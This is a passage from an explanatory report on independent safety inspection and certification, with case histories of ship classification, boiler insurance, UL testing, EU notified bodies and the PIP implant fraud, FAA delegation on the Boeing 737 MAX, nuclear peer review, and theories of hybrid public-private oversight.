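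RINA finished an annual survey of the *Erika* in November 1999. Less than three weeks later, the tanker broke in two off Brittany with 30,884 tonnes of heavy oil on board. ITIC's *ERIKA* reports that experts appointed by the French courts blamed severe corrosion inside two ballast tanks. In 2012 France's highest court upheld RINA's criminal conviction for the pollution.

Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake*, written soon after the accident, reported complaints that owners could "class-hop" too easily. But according to the inquiry, RINA inspected the ship before accepting it and found many problems. The more serious failure came later, when RINA certified the ship despite knowing its condition.

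When a ship moves between societies in IACS, a common procedure now has the new society ask the old one for the ship's survey status, which shows overdue surveys and any repairs the owner still has to make (IACS 2021). The EU also tightened its rules after the accident. A directive bars societies with business, personal or family links to a ship's owner from inspecting that ship (European Parliament, *Maritime safety*). Owners can still choose their society, but they can no longer leave a bad record behind so easily by switching.

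People harmed by a poor ship survey have often had trouble suing the classification society responsible for it. In 1995, Britain's House of Lords held that a society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo that sank with a ship its surveyor had allowed to sail.

### Boilers

A steam boiler that fails can destroy the building around it. During the 1850s, boilers in the United States exploded almost every four days, according to HSB, the insurer formerly known as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Congress had required inspections on steamboats since 1838, but owners of factory boilers mostly accepted that their boilers would occasionally explode and kill one or two workers.

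Steam users in Manchester made the first organised attempt to make boilers safer in 1855, when they set up an association to inspect them. The association did not offer insurance. A second English company combined inspection with insurance in 1859, and a group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, brought the combination to the United States in 1866. They thought insurance would give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and the insurer a reason to inspect them properly.

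In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for actuaries from about 1916, Fitch explains how boiler insurance worked. A factory with two boilers might buy $4,000 of cover for $40 a year. Inspection took about half of all premium income, which would leave the insurer $20 from this factory. If one such factory in 200 had a total loss each year, claims would use up the remaining income and leave nothing for salaries and commissions. Fitch warned that spending less on inspection was likely to increase claims by more than it saved.

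In 1915 the inspectors recorded 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. They found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. Fitch concludes that inspection prevented some disasters, which is very plausible, but he worked from the industry's own figures and did not compare insured boilers with uninsured ones.

He mentions one exception. Railway companies mostly left their locomotives' boilers uninsured, and these had an especially bad record. Explosions fell noticeably in the year or two before he wrote, after a federal agency began to control the boilers' design and inspection, so public inspectors could apparently reduce explosions too.

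Insurance also did nothing about owners who didn't buy it. More than 2,000 American boilers exploded in the 1880s, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. That was over twice as many per year as in the 1850s. There were far more boilers by then, so the risk per boiler may well have fallen, but the public still had good reason to be alarmed.

On March 10, 1905, an old boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The state set up a five-man board, which published boiler rules in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. Other states began writing their own rules, and manufacturers had to satisfy all of them. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an industry official who had seen a boiler with 22 different stamps.

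The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 to write a common boiler standard and published a 114-page code in 1915. Its authors were volunteers, including manufacturers, boiler users and government officials. The code had no legal force until a state adopted it, but most states eventually did. In 1919, chief inspectors from several states formed a national board to enforce the code uniformly.

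South Carolina and Wyoming, the last holdouts, still had no boiler safety law in April 2005, when insurers were urging South Carolina to pass one after a fatal explosion, according to Claims Journal (2005). Insurers had a commercial interest in such a law because they could supply the inspections, but they would also have to pay for explosions. South Carolina's rules now let an owner use proof of insurance as evidence of an inspection if it shows that the boiler passed one on schedule. In Illinois, a state inspector must examine each boiler first, and the insurer's inspector can do the later checks, according to the Illinois State Fire Marshal.

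Inspectors still find defects. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that Missouri issued more than 20,000 inspection certificates a year and that inspectors typically found about 2,000 boilers and pressure vessels in dangerous condition. The city of St. Louis did not require periodic inspections and relied instead on companies having a licensed engineer on site. One of those engineers died in an explosion in the city in 2017.

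### Electrical goods

Chicago's World's Fair of 1893 had miles of new wiring in buildings made of plaster and jute, and fire insurers considered refusing coverage. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, to examine the wiring, and decided to insure the fair partly because of his findings.

Merrill had already suggested to his employer, an insurers' association in Boston, that somebody should test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the association rejected the idea. After the fair, fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers backed him in Chicago, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016). He and three assistants set up a laboratory in a hayloft above a fire station.

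Underwriters Laboratories (UL) wrote many of the standards it tested against. It also sent inspectors to factories without warning to check that the goods matched the sample it had approved. Manufacturers' fees gradually replaced the insurers' money, so UL moved to an auditee-pays model. But fire insurers, shops and local building inspectors still wanted to see the mark, and an unreliable mark would have been worth little to them.

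The federal government gave UL an even stronger position in the 1970s. The new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required independent tests for certain workplace equipment, and its rules named UL and Factory Mutual, another laboratory with roots in insurance. Other laboratories could in theory qualify, but MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, found this hard in practice and sued.

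OSHA settled with MET in 1983 and promised to work on new rules. When none appeared, MET sued again, and a judge gave OSHA 120 days to finish them. The final rule, in the *Federal Register* (1988), removed the two names from 23 provisions and created a category of "nationally recognized testing laboratory". To qualify, a laboratory must be competent in the relevant tests, independent of the manufacturers and suppliers, and able to handle complaints. OSHA also made itself responsible for overseeing the laboratories. One contractors' group objected that the existing system worked well and that unfamiliar marks would confuse people. OSHA replied that there was no evidence of such confusion, and that doubts about UL's work were not its reason for removing the names.

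After a five-year grace period, UL had to apply for recognition like any other laboratory. The change gave manufacturers a choice of laboratory, which should lower prices but also makes auditor shopping possible. British cable testing had the same problem in the 1860s, and Britain responded by giving the work to one trusted body. OSHA instead accredited the laboratories.

### EU product rules

In the EU, a manufacturer can put many kinds of products on the market by declaring that they comply with the law and attaching the CE mark. The law sets general safety requirements, and private European standards bodies write the detailed standards. Brundage and colleagues explain that the manufacturer must keep technical documents to support the declaration and accept legal responsibility for it. National authorities check some products after they go on sale and can order recalls.

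For products with higher risks, a private organisation approved by an EU country, called a notified body, also has to examine the design, the manufacturer's quality system or the product itself. A wooden ruler can comply with EU law without a notified body's certificate, but a breast implant needs one. The manufacturer chooses a notified body from any EU country and pays its fees.

An outside certifier such as a notified body does not automatically pay for the damage when it passes a bad product, so it lacks the insurer's reason to be strict. It may lose its reputation or its licence, and perhaps a lawsuit, but it may also lose clients to competitors if it is strict.

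### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. From 1998, its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing and certification group. TÜV had to assess PIP's quality system and the design file for the implants, and return periodically to confirm that the company was following its approved procedures. EU law allowed TÜV to make surprise visits and test products, but did not explicitly require either.

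PIP's design file specified a medical-grade gel from an American supplier. For most of the 2000s, the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made itself from industrial silicone. TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that his staff hid the evidence before TÜV arrived. TÜV looked at documents describing the approved gel but never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested.

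French surgeons began reporting unusual numbers of ruptures. In March 2010, inspectors from the French regulator visited the factory, found the unapproved silicone and stopped sales. By then at least 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A British government review in 2012 found that the implants were roughly two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. The French government recommended removal as a precaution and paid for it.

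A court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud in 2013. PIP was bankrupt and its insurance covered only harm in France, so many women sued TÜV. The courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable.

| Court | Decision |
|---|---|
| Toulon commercial court, 2013 | TÜV was liable to women and distributors |
| Aix-en-Provence appeal court, 2015 | TÜV had met its obligations and was not liable |
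| European Court of Justice, 2017 | A notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. It had to act if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. National law decided whether patients could claim |
| German Federal Court, 2017 | A patient lost because nothing had alerted TÜV to a problem |
| France's highest court, 2018 | The 2015 decision could not stand, and another court had to hear the case again |
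| German Federal Court, 2020 | A notified body that breaches its duties can be liable to patients; a lower court had to reconsider a health insurer's claim |
| Paris appeal court, 2021 | TÜV had been negligent |

TÜV maintained that it had followed the law and that PIP had deceived it. PIP did deceive it, but a check that works only when the manufacturer is honest is of little use. The European Court's test requires a notified body to investigate once there are signs of trouble, but a body that does not look at invoices or implants will see few signs. The 1896 "watch-dog" standard for accountants had the same weakness.

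Elisabeth Schmitt, the German patient whose case went to the European Court, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. For example, suppose an implant needs 300 grams of gel and the company has bought ten tonnes of the approved kind, enough for about 33,000 implants. If the company has sold 100,000, most of them must contain something else.

### What the EU changed

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation now requires this comparison, where appropriate, for the highest-risk devices. A notified body must make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test samples from the factory or the market. It must normally replace its lead auditor for a manufacturer after three years. Experts from the European Commission and other EU countries help assess the notified bodies, which makes it harder for one lenient national authority to approve a weak one.

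These rules would have made PIP's fraud much harder to hide, and they did not change who chooses and pays the notified body. A manufacturer could still forge invoices, as the president of McKesson & Robbins had done in the 1930s, but its gel would also have to pass a laboratory test.

The stricter regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late, and there were too few approved notified bodies to reassess all the devices already on sale. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision that would remove the five-year limit on certificates and relax some of the periodic checks. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments to become law. Manufacturers had complained about cost and delay, and hospitals worried about losing useful devices, so there was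 a real case for simplifying the rules, although some of the burden comes from the checks that PIP would have failed.

### When insurers make certification work

In the three older cases (ships, boilers and electrical goods), the people who wanted a reliable check at first paid for it themselves, but this did not last in every case.

| | Who first demanded the check | Who paid | Who wrote the standard | When the state stepped in |
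|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Underwriters | Underwriters, later shipowners | Classification societies | Britain, from 1864 |
| Factory boilers in the US | Insurers and engineers | Boiler owners, through premiums | Insurers, then ASME's volunteers | Massachusetts in 1908, other states later |
| Electrical goods in the US | Fire insurers | Insurers and some manufacturers, later mostly manufacturers | UL | OSHA, for workplaces, in the 1970s |
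| Medical devices in the EU | Lawmakers | Manufacturers | Lawmakers and European standards bodies | From the start |

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that whether the auditee pays in American audit schemes typically depends on whether the auditor is private or public. Boiler insurance is a partial exception, because the owner pays for the inspection but the inspector works for the insurer, which has to pay if the boiler explodes.

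Inspection by insurers works best when losses are frequent and easy to measure. Boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to see within a few years which types were dangerous and whether inspections were saving money. But a ruptured implant might come to light years after the operation, and the notified body that certified it would not have to pay for the harm.

The insurer also has to bear a large enough share of the loss. For a long time, insurers considered cover of about $5,000 per boiler to be enough, but the Brockton explosion caused about $250,000 of property damage and killed 58 people. An insurer would therefore have had good reason to prevent ordinary explosions, but much less reason to spend heavily on preventing a rare disaster. Marine insurance could even make ships less safe. Samuel Plimsoll, the British politician who campaigned against overloading, argued that some owners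 had insured their ships so generously that they did not mind losing them.

Inspectors also need tests that someone else can repeat. An engineer can fill a boiler with water, raise the pressure above its normal level and see whether it leaks. If another engineer gets a different result, they can repeat the test, which makes a careless or corrupt inspector easier to catch. But a repeatable test doesn't help if nobody does it. A laboratory could have identified PIP's gel at any time, and measuring the steel in the *Erika*'s ballast tanks could have shown how thin it was.

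These conditions are drawn from schemes that survived, and often from accounts by the organisations that ran them. HSB and UL have published proud histories, but most failed insurers and testing laboratories have not. Fitch mentions that a second American company specialising in boiler insurance opened in 1883 and closed after "a brief and somewhat erratic career". It faced the same frequent explosions as the Hartford company and could have used the same tests. We would learn more about how often insurers make inspection work from its inspection records than from another history of a successful company.

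## How aviation and nuclear regulators share inspection with industry

American aviation had a government inspector almost from the start. In the early 1920s anyone could build an aeroplane and sell seats in it, and manufacturers asked for federal regulation because they thought most people would not fly without it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, setting traffic rules and certifying aircraft. The agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took over in 1958.

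The FAA can ground any American airliner, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut down any American commercial reactor. But both agencies depend on people paid by the industry for much of the checking.

### How the FAA certifies a design

An airliner needs three main approvals: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory's quality system, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. The type certificate usually takes five to eight years. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a five-member panel that the Transportation Secretary appointed to review the FAA's certification process, sets out the steps:

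1. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the design, especially anything new or unusual.
2. It applies, and the FAA assigns a team.
3. The FAA decides which rules the design must meet (the "certification basis").
4. The manufacturer submits plans saying how it will show that it meets each rule, for instance by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.
5. Inspectors check that the parts for testing match the drawings.
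6. Someone examines the results and finds that the design complies, or doesn't.
7. FAA pilots fly the aircraft to check the manufacturer's data.
8. A final board confirms that nothing is missing, and the FAA issues the certificate.

The manufacturer must always *show* that the design complies, and the FAA must *find* that it does. Under delegated certification, a manufacturer's employee can make the finding on the FAA's behalf.

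A manufacturer that changes an existing design can apply to amend the old certificate. The FAA then examines the changes and whatever they affect, and the rest of the design can stay under the older rules. Boeing used this route for the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The Special Committee asked many experts whether certifying the MAX as a new design would have made it safer, and they consistently said no. But the committee also wanted the FAA to examine more closely how successive changes combine, which is easy to neglect when each review covers only the latest changes.

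### Why manufacturers' employees make the FAA's findings

Aviation regulators share inspection with industry mainly because companies have more expertise and staff. The engineers who know most about a new wing usually work for the company that designed it. The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. The office oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated authority, or more than 60 for each FAA engineer. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Company staff therefore do most of the certification work, even though Stein and colleagues class aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement in every step of an audit.

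These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation. The report also describes how delegation changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, many of them company employees, and each had a contact at the agency. Under a 2005 rule, which took full effect in 2009, it could authorise a whole company instead. Boeing then chose and managed its own "authorised representatives", who dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers, so the FAA had far fewer questions to answer.

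An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that the old designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not make the decisions the FAA would make. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. Authorised representatives are internal auditors with a regulator's powers. They have excellent access and know the product well, but their employer sets their pay.

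The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety. This division is sensible, but it depends on someone telling the FAA which parts are new.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and do it again after the pilots corrected it.

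This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On the same aircraft the previous day, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

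By 2013, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The Special Committee's count differs, with Boeing starting with 35 of 93 certification plans, but both counts put Boeing's initial share between 30% and 40%. The FAA kept the certification work on the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years before delegating that too.

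In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the tail much further. Boeing did not submit certification documents on this change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). FAA flight-test staff knew of the redesign because it affected their tests, but they did not tell the office overseeing Boeing or the group responsible for pilot training. At about that time, the training group agreed to let Boeing take MCAS out of the flight manual. The training group and the oversight office learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

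Boeing's authorised representatives also knew things that the FAA did not.

| What people at Boeing knew | What they did about it |
|---|---|
| In 2013, staff feared that calling MCAS a "new function" could mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative approved describing it outside Boeing as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later said the team had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS |
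| In 2016, a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft when MCAS activated repeatedly | A representative questioned this. Boeing decided that it broke no requirement and made minor adjustments, and nobody passed the concern to the FAA |
| A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, and called the result "catastrophic" | Several representatives knew, and none told the FAA |
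| In 2017, an alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing kept delivering them, and a representative who knew did not tell the FAA |

The simulator result was the most important of these, because Boeing had assumed in its safety case that pilots would respond much faster. But the representatives' job was to decide whether the design met the rules, and no rule specifically required them to report such a result. A delegated system can leave the regulator almost as badly informed as in the PIP breast implant fraud, which needed forged records and hidden drums of silicone, even if nobody lies.

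In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### Pressure on Boeing's staff and on the FAA

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. Of the roughly 520 who replied, 39% had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's chief executive instead cited the 97% who understood how to report it.

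The 39% figure is alarming but a bit less precise than it looks. Only about a third of the representatives replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The House committee also describes the answers in two ways, as pressure that people "experienced" and as "potential" pressure that they perceived. Even so, 39% of the 520 respondents is about 200 people, and four in five of them had faced more than one such situation.

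The FAA had reason to know about the problem. In 2015 it settled 13 enforcement investigations with Boeing, partly over employees who were supposed to represent the FAA but had argued for the company. Boeing initially paid $12 million.

FAA staff reported pressure too. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure, including from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. Again, only a quarter of staff in the wider safety organisation replied, but there are also specific examples. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, one of his colleagues proposed a steel container around the lithium batteries of Boeing's 787, in case they caught fire. Although the FAA had the expertise to decide, its managers left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which decided that the batteries did not need a container. After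 two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required one.

Checking afterwards was a weak substitute. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that the FAA's oversight of companies doing delegated work often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious hazards. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing its staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to catch an unsafe design.

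### The case for delegation

The Special Committee concluded that delegation was "appropriate and effective" and warned against dismantling it. It noted that deaths on American airlines had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 financial year to 0.6 in 2019. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines had one passenger death. Manufacturers were making most of the FAA's findings during these years, so heavy delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

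The comparison makes the system look better than it was, though. The 1996 financial year was unusually bad, with three major crashes involving American airlines. The 2019 figure leaves out everyone who died on the MAX, because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also helped to reduce deaths, so the record can't show how much certification contributed, let alone delegated certification.

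The official reports differ less on the facts than in their conclusions. The Special Committee found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, and so did the Department of Transportation's inspector general in February 2021. But the inspector general added that the FAA had badly misunderstood MCAS and that Boeing's delegated staff were not independent enough. The House committee took two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules as proof that the rules were defective. Some of the difference comes from what each group set out to do, since the Special Committee described its work as a collaborative review, not an investigation, while the House committee had subpoena power and was inclined to assign blame. The House committee seems right about the rules, because a certification process needs to change if people can follow it correctly and still misunderstand the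 most dangerous new system on the aircraft.

It is less clear that the FAA would have prevented the crashes if it had kept responsibility for MCAS. The House committee thinks that fully informed FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger. However, some FAA staff knew about the redesign and apparently did not see it as a threat.

### The 2020 Act and Boeing's authority since then

Congress kept delegation but tried to fix it with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act requires the FAA to approve each new authorised representative individually, and gives representatives the right to speak directly to FAA staff. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA may not delegate a finding about a critical system until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Such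 a check might have alerted the FAA to the ten-second simulator test.

The Act also penalises managers who interfere with representatives. In February 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that involved pressure on representatives, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, and the Act allows larger fines. The Senate Commerce Committee found in 2020 that Boeing had also improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

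The Act required an expert panel to review Boeing's delegated unit, and the panel finished in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* makes 53 recommendations. It found that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish a representative through pay or through the ranking that determines who is laid off first. In January 2024, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. The inspector general later audited the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories and found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve production problems, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's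 Boeing Oversight Failures*.

The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025. Separately, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it began to let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. Alternating weeks could also test Boeing's inspectors. If they find far fewer faults than the FAA's inspectors do, that would suggest a problem with their inspections.

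### Nuclear power and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear companies also check one another. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. The operators there coped, but the lesson did not reach Three Mile Island. The accident released little radiation, but it damaged the reputation of every company with a reactor.

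By the end of the year, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff on loan from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work, interviews people and compares what it finds with INPO's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum.

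INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The company's chief executive receives the results, and the chief executives learn how their plants compare at a private annual meeting. INPO does not publish its reports. The companies say this makes staff more candid, which is plausible, but it also means people living near a plant cannot see its rating.

Unlike most companies, US nuclear operators pay for an inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), that can embarrass them in front of their peers. The political scientist Joseph Rees explained why in the title of his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. An accident at the worst plant could lead the government to close the best one, so every company has a reason to want the others inspected strictly. Most of the companies also sold electricity in separate regions when they founded INPO, so they lost little by sharing information.

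Insurance strengthens this interest. Under federal law, each plant has about $500 million of private liability cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to roughly $158 million per reactor. The companies also jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A nineteenth-century boiler insurer had a similar reason to inspect carefully. But the whole liability scheme would provide only about $16 billion, roughly a tenth of the Japanese government's estimate of the cost of the Fukushima disaster.

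The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one by the late 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

Peer pressure probably works only because the NRC backs it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the two top executives left early the next year. The NRC also keeps its own inspectors permanently at every plant and publishes their findings. It does delegate some work. For example, it generally accepts INPO's accreditation of a plant's training programme instead of repeating the review.

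### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked tube on top of the Davis-Besse reactor noticed that it had come loose. Cooling water, which contains boric acid in this kind of reactor, had leaked through the crack and eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the water, which was at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

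The corrosion had gone on for years and left plenty of signs. Crusts of boric acid covered much of the reactor's lid. Airborne rust clogged filters so quickly that staff were changing them every day or two instead of about once a month. INPO's teams visited the plant while the hole was growing and did not find it. The NRC's resident inspectors knew about boric acid on the lid but did not follow it up. The NRC's published indicators for the plant were all good.

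The NRC also nearly found the hole earlier. After similar cracks appeared at another plant, it asked operators in August 2001 to inspect their reactors by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, then accepted a compromise date in mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that wanting to save the company money had strongly influenced this decision, although the NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

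This case is evidence that the right incentives are not enough. INPO's members had about as strong a reason to find the hole as any private inspector could have, and its teams had good access and relevant experience. But the teams mainly assessed how people worked, and nobody cleaned the lid and looked at the metal. An inspector with no stake in the plant would have done better by examining the lid with a decent camera.

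### What the regulator has to keep

INPO's teams can criticise what they see more freely than Boeing's authorised representatives can. A visiting engineer from another company will not lose a pay rise for giving Davis-Besse a bad rating, and their own employer would help pay for an accident there. The FAA could not easily copy this, because Boeing has only one large rival in airliners and would not want that rival's engineers inspecting a new design.

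Even when the FAA delegates inspection to a manufacturer, it can decide for itself which parts of a design are dangerous, and it has to decide again whenever the design changes. It made this judgement once about MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, with Boeing's help, and Boeing then changed the software. To judge independently, the FAA needs enough senior engineers to understand the manufacturer's answers. It also needs the manufacturer's employees who inspect on its behalf to be able to report problems to it without asking their managers first.

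Regulators also have to do some of the inspecting themselves. The NRC had inspectors at Davis-Besse every working day, far more than the FAA could manage at Boeing, but they relied too much on what the company reported. A regulator has to physically repeat some private checks, though not all of them, especially where the company's account does not fit the other evidence.

Neither agency could delegate the decision to shut down a reactor or ground an aircraft, and both hesitated to make it. The NRC let Davis-Besse run for about six more weeks. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after most other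 countries had done so.

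## Theories of mixed public and private oversight

The FAA and Boeing split the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Congress could instead have given the FAA enough engineers to do it alone, or left aircraft safety to manufacturers and their insurers. Most of the other industries described so far also have some kind of split. Scholars call this hybrid governance, in which public and private bodies share the work of setting rules, gathering evidence, judging it and enforcing the rules. There are several theories of when it works, and they differ widely on what keeps the private bodies honest.

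### Why organisations share work at all

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets are good at organising work. A restaurant could hire a cook each evening from whoever offered the lowest price. But it would have to find the cooks, bargain with them and check that they can cook. The costs of doing this, called transaction costs, soon make it cheaper to employ one cook and give orders. Oliver Williamson developed this into a theory of when a company should buy something rather than make it. He at first thought that arrangements between the two were unstable, but by 1985 had decided that they were common, as Ménard recounts in *Hybrids* (2021).

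In a hybrid, such as a franchise or an airline alliance, organisations stay legally separate and keep control of their main assets, but pool some resources and decisions. *The Economics of Hybrid Organizations* (Ménard, 2004) describes a study of 38 homebuilders, who chose over 80% of their subcontractors by negotiation instead of formal bidding. Almost all had worked with the same partners for more than five years, and one relationship had lasted 37 years.

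Ménard predicts tighter and more centralised control over a partnership when the partners' shared investments are more specific and uncertainty is more serious. An investment is specific if it would be worth much less outside the relationship. An inspector who spends three years learning one manufacturer's flight software has made such an investment, and each side can then exploit the other's dependence. Uncertainty matters because nobody can write a contract that covers every event. An agreement in 2013 to delegate work on the MAX could hardly have specified what to do if Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016. Ménard's prediction fits the extremes fairly well. A kettle maker can buy a standard test from any of several laboratories, while the NRC keeps its own inspectors at every reactor.

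Scott Masten, another economist, objected that hybrids are so varied that researchers have to study them case by case. Geoffrey Hodgson worried that the concept would blur the legal definition of a firm. Ménard replies that hybrids have a lot in common, such as partners who rely on deliberately incomplete contracts and often keep competing with each other. That is a reasonable answer to Masten, since researchers can test the prediction about tighter control in very different industries.

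A bigger problem with applying the theory to audits is that the theory concerns partners who all expect to gain and can leave if they don't. Airline passengers are not partners in the arrangement between the FAA and Boeing. An arrangement can last for decades because it is cheap for the regulator and the manufacturer, while others bear the risk. Stein and colleagues, who adapt Ménard's factors to AI, assume but do not show that an audit works well when the auditor suits the conditions.

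### Persuasion with a threat behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive regulation*, argue that a regulator should start gently with a company that breaks the rules and escalate only if that fails. They picture the options as an enforcement pyramid. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) gives the usual steps, from the base up: explaining the rule, then warning letters or civil penalties, then criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. Most cases should end near the base.

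In game theory, a regulator that expects to deal with a company again does better by cooperating first, punishing the company if it cheats, and forgiving it once it complies. Fining every company for every slip will annoy those that meant to comply, and they will start hiding problems. But if the regulator only uses persuasion, companies that didn't mean to comply will exploit it.

The middle steps make the regulator's threats believable. A regulator whose only sanction is closing a power station has no real threat in most cases, because nobody expects it to do that over a missing form. The top step matters too. Braithwaite (2014) explains in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* that a tougher final sanction puts more pressure on everyone to settle at a lower step, so the regulator rarely has to use it. INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had little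 effect until the NRC shut the plant, roughly as this theory predicts.

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, object that starting gently is a bad idea if the first violation could kill hundreds of people, and that a regulator facing a catastrophic risk may have to start with its strongest sanctions. The defence is that starting low is only a presumption, which the regulator can set aside. That seems right in principle, but the regulator has to do so in time, usually with incomplete evidence and over the industry's objections. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA started low, with a reminder to pilots.

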